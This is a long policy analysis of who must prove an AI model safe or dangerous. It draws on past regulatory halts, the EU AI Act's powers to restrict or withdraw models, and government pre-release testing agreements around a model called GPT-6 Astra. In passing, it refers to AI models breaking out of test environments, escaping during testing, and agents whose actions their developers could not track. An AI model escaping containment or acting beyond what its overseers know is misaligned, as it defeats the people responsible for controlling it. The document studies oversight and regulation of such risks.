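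The American public is still worried about AI. In a poll cited by CBS News, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, and eight in ten said it was extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control. The break-ins may have worried people more than any published warning did. Officials are probably more likely than the public to start ignoring developers' admissions, even if every one is accurate, because they read many more of them and usually see the model go on sale without an obvious disaster.

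## Who must prove safety or danger, and past halts before harm was proven

An official who takes a developer's admission of uncertainty seriously needs to know what the law lets her do before safety or danger is proven. That depends largely on the burden of proof, the rule that determines which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Evidence about an unverified model is inconclusive by definition, so this rule often determines what happens to the model.

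### Permission first, or intervention after evidence

In a permission regime, a company may not sell a product until an authority accepts that it is safe enough, so a product whose safety is in doubt stays off the market. Most countries treat new medicines and airliners this way. In an intervention regime, the company may sell the product until an authority has grounds to stop it, and doubt alone is not enough. Most consumer goods and nearly all software reach the public this way. Larch, the invented model whose trial with forty students was inconclusive, would stay off the market in a permission regime and go on sale in an intervention regime, even with the same official reading the same trial results.

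AI companies have proposed both requiring proof of danger to block a model and requiring proof of safety to release one. Amodei's June 2026 plan would let the government block a model if tests revealed unacceptable risk. Taken literally, this would allow a model through after an inconclusive test. OpenAI's later proposal would require developers to prove their safeguards adequate, so a model with an inconclusive result would be held back.

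Placing the burden of proof on either the regulator or the developer can lead to bad decisions. If a product has probability p of causing a harm of size H, a halt that costs C is worthwhile when p × H > C. Suppose the harm would cost $200 billion and the halt $2 billion, so that a halt is worthwhile whenever p is above 1%. A regulator who must show that the harm is more likely than not can act only when p is above 50%, so the law forbids worthwhile halts when p is between 1% and 50%. If the developer must instead show that p is below 0.1%, a model with a p of 0.5% stays off the market, even though its expected harm is $1 billion and keeping it off costs $2 billion. Nobody can reliably estimate p for an unverified model, but the example shows why the right burden of proof depends on the size of the potential harm and the cost of a halt.

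### The precautionary principle

Environmental lawyers have argued for decades about who must prove safety or danger, under the name of the precautionary principle. Governments adopted a weak form of it in 1992, in Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. When there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, Principle 15 provides that "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. It doesn't oblige anyone to act, and it doesn't specify who has to prove what.

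The strong form of the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. In January 1998 the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) convened a group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, who agreed that the proponent should bear this burden "rather than the public". Advocates wanted the change because the public normally had to prove a substance dangerous, while products were "innocent until proven guilty", according to an advocates' handbook that California's environmental agency included in its papers on environmental justice (CalEPA, 2003). The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* points out that the strong form also differs in not being limited to serious or irreversible threats.

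In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection to the strong principle, calling it "literally paralyzing" because every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk. A ban on a new drug leaves some patients untreated, and a ban on nuclear power may mean burning more coal. Requiring proof of safety before any action would therefore block these bans too. The same problem applies to AI, since withholding a model that finds software flaws keeps it from both attackers and the people who would have repaired those flaws.

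Sunstein accepts the weak form, and his argument does not refute it. Defenders of the strong form can answer that the Wingspread statement also calls for examining alternatives, including no action, so its drafters did not ignore the risks of a ban. This reply is fair, but it gives up much of the strong form, because anyone who compares the risks of all the alternatives is no longer relying on the burden of proof alone.

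In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed applying a strict precautionary principle only where nobody can assign reliable probabilities, where some options have unacceptable worst outcomes, and where people care little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees. Under those conditions the principle does give guidance, which is to avoid the worst outcome. Doubts about alignment arguably meet the first two conditions. It is much less clear that they meet the third, because many people expect AI to bring enormous benefits, such as cures for diseases.

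American drug law also offers a practical reply to Sunstein's objection. It has put the burden of proof on drug companies since 1938, and new drugs still reach the market every year. The objection is strong against precaution as a guide to every decision, but much weaker against a rule that covers one class of products and specifies the evidence required.

### Thalidomide

In September 1960 the drug company Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sleeping pill, in the United States. Dozens of other countries already allowed it, according to the FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey*. Kelsey had joined the agency as a medical reviewer the month before. She recalled in an FDA oral history that her supervisors gave her the application because they thought sleeping pills would be easy.

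She found about thirty doctors' reports in it, many closer to testimonials than scientific studies. In early 1961 she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about painful nerve damage in long-term users. Merrell's representative already knew of the problem but hadn't mentioned it. Kelsey reasoned that a drug that could harm an adult within months might also harm a fetus exposed to it for nine, and she asked for evidence that it was safe in pregnancy. Merrell had none and offered to put a warning on the label.

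Merrell, the manufacturer, had to supply evidence that thalidomide was safe, and Kelsey based her objections largely on the fact that "there was no evidence that it was safe". Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* describes her as having to prove the drug unsafe in order to refuse it, but her own account and the FDA's history contradict this. Although Merrell bore the burden of proof, a drug automatically became legal to sell if the FDA raised no objection within 60 days, and staff got a reminder on the fifty-ninth. A law that shifts the burden to AI developers can still let a model through if the reviewers run out of time.

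On 30 November 1961 Merrell told the FDA that the German manufacturer was withdrawing thalidomide because of a possible link with birth defects. The drug had injured thousands of babies abroad, many of them born with severely shortened limbs. Kelsey admitted that the news surprised her, because she had worried mainly about nerve damage. If the FDA had needed to prove danger before it could intervene, she would have had only the nerve damage to work with, and a warning label would probably have settled that. The requirement to show safety kept the drug off the market and so protected people from a harm that nobody at the FDA had thought of.

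Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962, 18 months after filing it. But the company had already given the drug to more than 1,000 American doctors for what it called trials, and had told some of them not to bother much with records. The FDA counted about 17 affected births in the country, roughly half of them involving drug supplied for those trials. Kelsey's veto covered sale but not testing, a large gap that a veto over AI releases would also leave. Congress closed much of that gap in 1962 by requiring companies to send the FDA their safety data before testing a drug on people, and doctors to get patients' consent.

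### Two pauses in biology

Scientists imposed the next halt on themselves. By the early 1970s they could join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. Nobody knew whether a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus could infect people. In July 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone experiments that gave bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that used DNA from animal viruses.

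The letter had no legal force, but nobody is known to have defied it. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with containment matched to the estimated danger. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this into rules for the researchers it funded, who no longer had to prove an experiment safe as long as they contained it well enough. The NIH relaxed the rules over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

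It helped that the field was small, that its leading figures had signed the letter, and that there was little money to lose. Genentech, the first well-known company built on the technique, was founded in 1976, after the pause. AI developers have far more to lose from a voluntary halt.

In October 2014 the White House suspended new federal funding for gain-of-function research that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or help them spread through the air between mammals. It also asked scientists already doing such work to pause voluntarily. Supporters said the experiments would help the world prepare for pandemics, while critics feared that a leak would start one. Nobody could say how likely a leak was. A consultancy then wrote a report of more than 1,000 pages on the risks and benefits, but it could compare the dangers of different experiments more confidently than it could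 estimate the absolute danger of any of them.

The pause lasted a little over three years, until December 2017, when the government began to permit individual projects after a review in which officials had to judge whether the benefits justified the risks. Nobody had shown by then that the research was safe. The review still did not cover privately funded laboratories. The disagreement continued, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered a new stop to federal funding for dangerous research of this kind.

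### Nuclear plants in California and modified crops in Europe

In 1976 California barred new nuclear plants until its energy commission found that the federal government had approved a demonstrated technology for permanently disposing of high-level waste. Utilities could not meet this condition themselves, however safe their reactors were. Two of them challenged the law, and the dispute reached the U.S. Supreme Court in *PG & E v. State Energy Comm'n* (1983).

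Federal law reserves the regulation of radiation safety to the federal government, so California defended its law on economic grounds. It argued that without a place to put the waste, a plant might have to close early and leave customers with the bill. The Court accepted this unanimously, which surprised many observers, according to Tarlock (1983) in *California Need Not Go Nuclear*. The article *PG&E and Silkwood* describes the concern with economics as only "ostensibly" the law's basis. The ruling let California stop the plants on economic grounds, although many of its citizens wanted them stopped for safety reasons.

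California's nuclear ban has lasted 50 years because the federal government still has no permanent disposal site for nuclear waste. Bloomberg Government's *California Reconsiders Nuclear Amid AI Power Supply Crunch* (2026) reported in March that electricity demand from AI had added to the pressure to lift the ban. ExchangeMonitor's *California lawmakers backtrack on removing state nuclear ban* (2026) reported that a bill introduced in February would have allowed newer reactor designs, but lawmakers had reduced it to a study by May.

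Europe stopped approving new genetically modified crops after October 1998. Companies already had to apply for approval, and member states voted on each crop. In June 1999 five governments, including those of France and Italy, announced that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules on labelling and on tracing modified ingredients. Critics worried about allergies, harm to insects and genes spreading to wild plants, but the EU's own scientific committees had often assessed the same products favourably.

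The halt ended in May 2004, after the new rules took effect, when the European Commission approved a type of sweet maize. The United States, Canada and Argentina had already complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), and in 2006 its panel found that the EU had caused undue delay in 24 of the 27 applications it examined. The EU broke the trade rules by failing to reach decisions. The panel did not object to requiring approval first, and it did not decide whether the crops were safe. The trade rules let a country act provisionally when it has too little evidence to assess a risk, but the panel rejected this defence for several national bans because EU scientists had already assessed the risks.

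The ruling was narrower than is commonly believed. It still suggests a risk for any government that wants to hold back a foreign AI model by not acting on the application, though it is doubtful that the same trade rules would cover software.

### The Benzene decision

American courts have been stricter with a regulator that wanted to act before it had proof. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) lowered the workplace limit for benzene from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene is an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia at high exposures. Under its general policy for substances that cause cancer, OSHA assumed that no level was safe unless industry proved otherwise, and set the lowest limit companies could feasibly meet. OSHA estimated that the rule required investments of about $266 million and gave extra protection to 35,000 workers.

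The evidence that benzene caused harm at low exposures was thin. A Dow Chemical study had found three leukaemia deaths among 594 workers, against an expected 0.2, and those three had apparently never encountered more than 9 parts per million. But the three had probably also worked with other suspect chemicals, and workers with much higher exposure had no leukaemia deaths. OSHA answered that it could not rule out benzene as the cause.

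In *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*, the Supreme Court case usually called Benzene, Stevens (1980) wrote that OSHA had to find a significant risk before it could regulate, and that the agency bore the burden of showing that such a risk was "at least more likely than not". The Court struck down OSHA's benzene limit by five votes to four. Only three justices signed the passage on the burden of proof, though a fourth, Lewis Powell, also thought OSHA had failed to meet its burden, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Industrial Union Dept. AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Inst*.

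OSHA's policy closely resembles Anthropic's 2025 rule, which applies the same protections to unclear cases as to those that have crossed the threshold. A company can bind itself to such a rule, but OSHA could not impose one on others without clearer permission from Congress.

The agency had to show only that a significant risk probably existed, not that harm was probable. Stevens suggested that a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly inhaling petrol vapour might well be significant, while a one-in-a-billion chance from a drink of water could not be. He also allowed the agency to make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. A regulator applying this test to AI would not have to prove that a model will help somebody build a weapon. Good evidence of a one-in-a-thousand chance might be enough. A developer's failure to rule out that danger would probably not be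 enough by itself, because it gives no estimate of the chance.

The decision was still affecting regulation in 1985, when the government declined to set an exposure limit for dust in cottonseed mills because it lacked evidence of a significant risk. According to a Justice Department brief, medical experts agreed the dust was biologically active and unanimously recommended health checks for the workers. By 1986 the danger of benzene was "undisputed", according to the D.C. Circuit's *In re United Steelworkers of America, AFL-CIO-CLC*, and in 1987 OSHA adopted the same limit of 1 part per million, this time with numerical estimates of the risk. Demanding proof had delayed the rule by nine years. The delay probably caused fewer deaths than its length suggests, because many workplaces were already far below the old limit. Of 496 exposed petrochemical workers in one survey, only 60 encountered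 more than 1 part per million.

The Court was interpreting one statute, and Stevens noted that Congress had put the burden on industry in some other laws on toxic substances. Congress could do the same for AI. If Congress passed an AI law that didn't mention the burden of proof, the agency would ordinarily bear it, so the evidence standards in the EU AI Act and in American bills deserve close reading.

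### Which conditions recur

| Case | Length of halt | Gate already in law | Who had to stop | What people could use instead | Condition for lifting the halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide | 18 months, until the company withdrew | Yes | One company | Other sleeping pills | Adequate evidence of safety |
| Recombinant DNA | 7 months, longer for the riskiest work | No | A small research field | Other experiments | Agreement on containment |
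| California's nuclear plants | 50 years so far | No, the state created one | A few utilities | Other sources of electricity | Approved waste disposal |
| Modified crops in the EU | About five and a half years | Yes | A few seed companies | Conventional crops | Rules on labelling and tracing |
| Gain-of-function research | 3 years and 2 months | Only over federal funding | A few laboratories | Other methods, for some questions | A new review policy |
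| Benzene | None, the stricter limit came 9 years late | No, OSHA had to justify its rule | Thousands of employers | Other solvents, for some uses | Not applicable |

All five halts involved few actors and products that had substitutes. Each halt also stopped something new. Merrell had not yet started selling thalidomide in the United States, and California let existing nuclear plants keep running. Benzene, by contrast, was already in use across several industries. If this pattern holds, holding back a new AI model should be easier than withdrawing one that customers rely on.

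A legal requirement for prior approval was useful but not essential for a halt. It allowed a single reviewer, new to her job, to delay a drug that much of the world had accepted. Without such a requirement, a halt required either a new statute or the cooperation of nearly everyone in the field.

How long a halt lasts seems to depend mostly on the condition set for ending it. Halts that required a conference, a review policy or labelling rules ended within months or a few years, because scientists or governments could meet those conditions themselves. California made its halt depend on something that neither the state nor the utilities could deliver. A law that barred frontier models until somebody verified their alignment would have the same problem, since no accepted method of verification exists. A condition requiring isolation or monitoring would be easier to meet but would give less assurance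 of safety.

### The halts that nobody remembers

These cases are famous because somebody called a halt, so they are a poor sample for testing whether few actors and good substitutes lead to halts. Testing that also requires cases where both conditions were present but nobody called a halt, and historians have less reason to write about those.

In the autumn of 1924, several workers who made the lead additive for petrol in New Jersey died of poisoning. The Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive, suspended sales in May 1925 while a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General investigated. The conditions were much like those of the pause on recombinant DNA. There was one seller, fuel makers had alternatives such as alcohol, and everybody knew what would end the pause. But the committee looked for proof of harm. It studied about 250 men for a few months, too short a time to be likely to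 find damage that took years to appear. It found no good grounds for a ban and recommended further research. Sales resumed in 1926, and the United States did not ban leaded petrol for road vehicles until 1996.

Unnecessary halts may be missing from the record too. In a 2013 report for the European Environment Agency, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases that critics had called false alarms and found only four in which regulators had clearly acted against a risk that turned out not to exist. This is some evidence that false alarms are rarer than people think. But some of the other 84 risks were still in dispute, and in other cases no regulator had acted, so the 84 can't all be counted as justified halts.

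The harm a halt does is also hard to see when the risk was real. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the drug law passed after thalidomide had cut the number of new drugs by more than half, and that patients had lost more from the law than they gained. Other economists disputed how much of the fall the law had caused. Patients who die because a good drug arrived late rarely know the reason, while newspapers reported on the children thalidomide had injured. Drug reviewers therefore have reason to be too cautious. Officials who oversee AI may face the opposite incentive, because the companies and customers who would lose from a halt are easy to identify, and the catastrophe it might prevent has no victims yet.

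## The European Union's power to restrict or withdraw a model

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model, and can fine the developer for refusing. Developers do not need the Commission's permission to release a model, so the Commission has to intervene if it wants to limit one. For an unverified model, the most important question is how much evidence the Commission needs before it can do so.

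The powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties they enforce. The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, carries out most of the enforcement.

### Which models the Act covers and what their developers must do

The strictest rules apply to models "with systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning roughly that it matches the most advanced models. Nobody has to show that it is dangerous. The Commission presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. It can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Outside estimates put even GPT-4, from 2023, above 10^25, so GPT-6 Astra almost certainly qualifies.

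Article 52, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the condition. The AI Office should therefore know about a very large model before its training ends.

Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) summarises the developer's four duties under Article 55: test the model, including with simulated attacks; assess and reduce the systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from cyberattacks. But Article 55 sets no level of risk above which a release is illegal, so a developer that has tested its model properly and still cannot say whether it is safe has not obviously broken the law.

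### From a warning to a withdrawal

| Step | Condition | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Alert from the scientific panel (Article 90) | Reason to suspect a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level | Nothing yet |
| Request for information (Article 91) | The Commission needs the information to assess compliance | Answer |
| Evaluation of the model (Article 92) | The answers are insufficient, or the AI Office is investigating a systemic risk | Give access to the model |
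| Request for mitigation (Article 93) | Necessary and appropriate, and an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk | Add safeguards |
| Request for restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | Necessary and appropriate | Limit the model's availability or take it off the market |
| Fine (Article 101) | The developer broke the rules or refused a request, intentionally or negligently | Pay up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

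The panel has 60 independent experts. Its alerts do not oblige the Commission to act, and the AI Office can investigate without one. Before it evaluates a model, the Office must consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, where the member states sit. The Office can bring in outside experts and ask for access to the model through an API (a connection that lets other software use the model) or for the source code.

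The conditions for an evaluation suit an unverified model well, because the AI Office can open one to find out whether there is a risk. Deciding what to do next is harder if the evaluation is as inconclusive as the developer's own tests.

### Whether a withdrawal needs a "serious and substantiated concern"

Article 93 uses the phrase "serious and substantiated concern" only in its clause on mitigation. The clause on restriction, withdrawal and recall mentions neither such a concern nor an evaluation. Read literally, the article requires both before the Commission can request a better filter, but lets it request the whole model's removal from the market whenever that is "necessary and appropriate".

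There is a sensible reason for this apparent mistake. Article 93 covers all general-purpose models, including small ones that could never pose a systemic risk. If every withdrawal required concern about a systemic risk, the Commission could never remove a small model whose developer persistently refused to supply its technical documentation.

The Commission can also request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the duty of foreign developers to appoint an EU representative. Oddly, that clause omits Article 55, which contains the safety duties. The Commission can fine a developer for testing a dangerous model carelessly, but to request changes to the model's safeguards, it must first carry out an evaluation and then use the clause on mitigation.

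The literal reading would probably not help the Commission much in court, because EU judges require its measures to be proportionate. A measure must be suitable for its purpose, no milder measure may achieve that purpose equally well, and its burden must not be excessive compared with its benefit. A developer told to withdraw a model would ask why stricter filters weren't enough. The Commission would struggle to answer without evidence about the model and its safeguards, which it would naturally get from an evaluation. So in practice, the standard for withdrawing a model because it is dangerous is probably at least as high as the standard for requiring mitigation.

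The evidence required is still less than proof. In 1998 the EU banned the antibiotic virginiamycin from animal feed because resistant bacteria might spread to people. Its scientific committee had advised that the evidence did not justify a ban. The manufacturer sued, and in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002) the EU's lower court upheld the ban. The judges held that the authorities could act before anyone had proved the danger, but not on a "purely hypothetical" risk that the available scientific data did not adequately support. That case concerned public health, where EU law is especially cautious, and a court might give the Commission less discretion over software.

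Under this standard, a statement that nobody can rule out a danger would not justify a withdrawal on its own. Such a statement is better evidence when it is based on measured results. In the Larch example, the students who used the model did somewhat better, which gives the concern some support. The Commission could probably defend a request for stronger biology filters, but it would have more trouble defending a withdrawal unless it could show that the filters fail.

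### Is there a veto before release?

The Act probably does not give the Commission a clear power to block a model's first release. It lets authorities "prohibit or restrict" the sale of dangerous AI systems (finished products, as opposed to the models inside them), but Article 93, which covers models, uses "restrict" and not "prohibit". The Act also generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. One could argue that limiting a release to nobody still counts as restricting it, but a court might not accept that.

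The gap may matter less than it seems, because the Commission could prepare its case during testing and send the request on the day of release. A developer that expected this would have good reason to delay the release. A model can also count as being on the market before customers get it, for example when a company uses it internally for processes essential to a product or service it provides to others, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

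### If a developer refuses

The Commission only "requests" measures under Article 93, but it can fine a developer that doesn't comply. Before imposing a fine, it must send the developer its preliminary findings and hear the developer's reply. The same fines apply to a developer that withholds access to its model or gives misleading information.

The 3% cap is based on turnover in the previous financial year, so it is weak against very fast-growing companies. A company that earned €15 billion last year and now earns at a rate of €60 billion a year would risk at most €450 million, or less than three days of its current revenue. Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment", the usual way to make continued refusal expensive, but does not expressly authorise the Commission to impose one. These articles also do not let the Commission switch a model off or order hosting companies to block it.

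The AI Office also oversees AI systems that a developer builds on its own model, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. ChatGPT is such a system, so the AI Office might be able to act against it under the rules for dangerous systems even if the dispute about the model were unresolved.

A developer can challenge a withdrawal at the General Court in Luxembourg and then appeal to the Court of Justice. Under Article 93 the Commission only "requests" the measure, but the threat of a fine should make it binding enough to challenge. Suing doesn't suspend the measure. To get it suspended, the developer has to persuade a judge that its case is arguable and that waiting would cause serious and irreparable harm. EU judges rarely accept lost sales as irreparable, so the model would probably stay off the market during the case. Judges usually give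 the Commission some latitude on technical questions, but they can cancel, reduce or increase a fine as they see fit.

Few disputes are likely to get that far. The developer of a model with systemic risk can offer to add safeguards, and the Commission can make that promise binding and close the case. If the doubt is about the model's alignment, the developer could promise to isolate and monitor it.

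### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act doesn't define an acceptable risk, so developers turn to the voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter requires signatories to assess four named systemic risks, including loss of control, and to look for others.

Before releasing a model, a signatory to the Code must decide whether each risk is acceptable by comparing it with criteria the signatory has set in advance, adding a safety margin for the limits of its tests and the possible failure of its safeguards. If it finds a risk unacceptable, it must reduce the risk before proceeding, and must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model where necessary. The safety margin is the closest thing in EU rules to a burden of proof on the developer, because a signatory that follows the Code honestly has to count its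 own uncertainty against release.

But the developer chooses the criteria and the size of the margin. The AI Office normally gets the developer's report on the model by the time it goes on sale. The office can object that the criteria were too lax or that the developer ignored them, but by then customers may already be using the model.

The Code's signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter in 2025, and Meta refused to sign, complaining of legal uncertainty. A company that doesn't sign still has to obey the Act and must show by other means that it complies. The Commission also takes commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine, which gives signatories a small further advantage.

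### What the AI Office could have done about Astra

Five days after the powers took effect, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's Critical threshold in cybersecurity. The table is based on the assumption that European customers got Astra when others did. The Commission declined to comment when asked in September about particular models and their availability in the EU.

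| Date in 2026 | Event | What the AI Office could do | What it is known to have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI admits its doubt | Ask for the test results, and perhaps evaluate the model | Nothing public about Astra |
| 24 August | Astra is still unreleased | The same | Sent its first formal requests for information |
| 1 September | OpenAI finds that Astra is Critical | The same, with stronger grounds | Nothing public about Astra |
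| 3 September | Rollout begins | Evaluate Astra, then request mitigation, restriction or withdrawal | Nothing public about Astra |
| 9 October | The scientific panel meets | Respond to an alert, if the panel sends one | Discussed the recent incidents with the panel |
| 6 November | Astra has been on sale for two months | All of the above | Sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about incidents |

By early December the European Commission had not announced an evaluation of Astra, a request for mitigation or a fine. It may have done more in private. In a published answer about the new powers, the Commission described its confidential "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as the AI Office's "first tool of choice", and said it might use its formal powers if dialogue was not enough.

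The August requests are the best-documented step. The lawyer Mätzler dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives 29 August, but Borak (2026) reported on the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, so they cannot all date from the 29th.

Each was titled "Simple request for information". In other parts of EU law, a company may ignore a simple request, though it may not answer one falsely. Under Article 91, which has no such exception, the developer "shall supply the information requested", and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to do so. These requests were therefore probably binding despite their title.

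According to Mondaq, the Commission's requests to more than 30 companies were about copyright and summaries of training data. News reports that cite this figure make the inquiry into safety sound larger than it was. A separate set of requests covered security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release, and the Commission did not name the recipients. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reported that the Commission left out some developers because it had already been in close dialogue with them.

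Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Portuguese journalists in November that all the companies had answered and that the AI Office was analysing the replies. She also described the new questions of 6 November, which were basic ones to be asking almost four months after the break-in at Hugging Face. According to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which of them happened in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed.

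The Act may not cover that break-in, because OpenAI was testing the models at the time. A Commission official conceded that the rules don't apply during testing but argued that they start to apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Some legal experts disagree, and the argument seems strained, since a model that escapes has not gone on sale. The Commission has a simpler argument for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. If OpenAI was already selling Sol in the EU, it had to report serious incidents and control Sol's risks.

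Virkkunen takes a stricter view of releasing models than the law she enforces. She said in October that companies' warnings about their models might be marketing, but that a company which calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. OpenAI had by then been selling, for about six weeks, a model it rated Critical. Such a release is not in itself illegal under the Act.

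### Staff, access, trade and the preference for dialogue

The AI Office has few people for this work. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, and the Commission announced 38 more staff for the office as the powers took effect. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

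Astra's rollout began less than four weeks after OpenAI first admitted its doubt, and an office of this size could hardly have finished an independent evaluation in that time. The staff shortage is a weaker explanation for the three months that followed. It doesn't explain why the questions about incidents took until November, since a few people could have written them.

The Commission has had the legal power to demand access to a model since August, and Anthropic had already offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Mythos. But in mid-September the Commission was still building secure environments for testing the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Without a safe place to run a model that can break out of test environments, the right to examine it is of limited use.

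The Commission also lacked information. In late July its officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about their incidents before making them public, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. By November, Virkkunen was saying that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and had no overview of them. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported that she added that the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. If she is right, a duty to report incidents cannot inform regulators of all of them.

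Trade pressure may have influenced the AI Office, but there is no direct evidence that it did. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules hurt American technology companies, and nearly all the models in question are American. The Commission still fined Google €890 million under another digital law in July 2026, so the threat had not stopped it from penalising an American company. But forcing a popular American model off the European market would be a much bigger provocation than a fine, so the Google case is only moderate evidence that the Commission would be willing to do it.

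The Commission's stated preference for dialogue explains its conduct better than trade does. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the first actions are always requests for information and that investigations can follow. The AI Office has slowly followed the approach she described.

The AI Office may also have looked at Astra's safeguards and seen no need to go further. The safeguards stopped nearly all exploit work in OpenAI's tests of the version for ordinary customers. To defend a withdrawal in court, the Commission would have had to explain why that was insufficient.

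## Government testing agreements that give access but no veto

UK AISI had experienced testers but no legal right to see GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI gave it access, and the institute tested the model before the public release, as ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reported. The European Commission did have a legal right to examine Astra, but in September 2026 it was still building a secure place to run models like it.

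UK AISI could not have stopped that release, whatever it found. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee in October that the institute does not certify, approve or reject models, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026). The US government's agreements with developers do not include a veto either. Officials in both countries can therefore learn that a model is unverified, or worse, but have no power under these agreements to block its release.

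### What the agreements provide

The American testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Under its earlier name, the US AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. Its parent agency, NIST, called them "first-of-their-kind" in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute got access to major new models before and after their public release, and planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

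CAISI signed similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. By then it had renegotiated its two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported. Officials did not say what had changed, or which models CAISI had examined in its roughly 40 evaluations, according to Jurnalul's *Guvernul SUA intensifică supravegherea inteligenței artificiale dezvoltate de companiile tech*.

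| Arrangement | Developers | Access | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, August 2024, since renegotiated | OpenAI, Anthropic | Before and after release | CAISI can suggest improvements |
| CAISI, May 2026 | Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | Before and after release | No announced power to intervene |
| UK AISI, since 2023 | Major developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Usually before release | UK AISI can warn the developer |
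| US executive order, June 2026 | Any developer that opts in | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners | No power to refuse a release |

Developers may give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). Testers can use these versions to see what a model could do for an attacker who got past its refusals. They also need the version customers will get, to measure its safeguards.

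NIST did not announce any duty to publish the results. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), CAISI had stopped publishing its research by November, and Congress had been asking why since August. By November, the centre had another new name and no permanent head. Two former officials said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear this could let politicians suppress the findings, while others hope it will bring the centre influence and money. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart spends.

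UK AISI publishes some results, but Parliament has had trouble questioning it. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained in September that its request to meet the institute had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, signed on 2 June 2026, created a second route to early access. It gave federal agencies 60 days to build a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that determination.

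The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework that lets a developer ask whether its model qualifies. The framework also lets the developer give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with "other trusted partners". The developer and the government can then choose those partners together.

The order allows the government up to 30 days of access, ending when the first outside partners get the model. That could be long before the public does, although news reports often described the period as 30 days before release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

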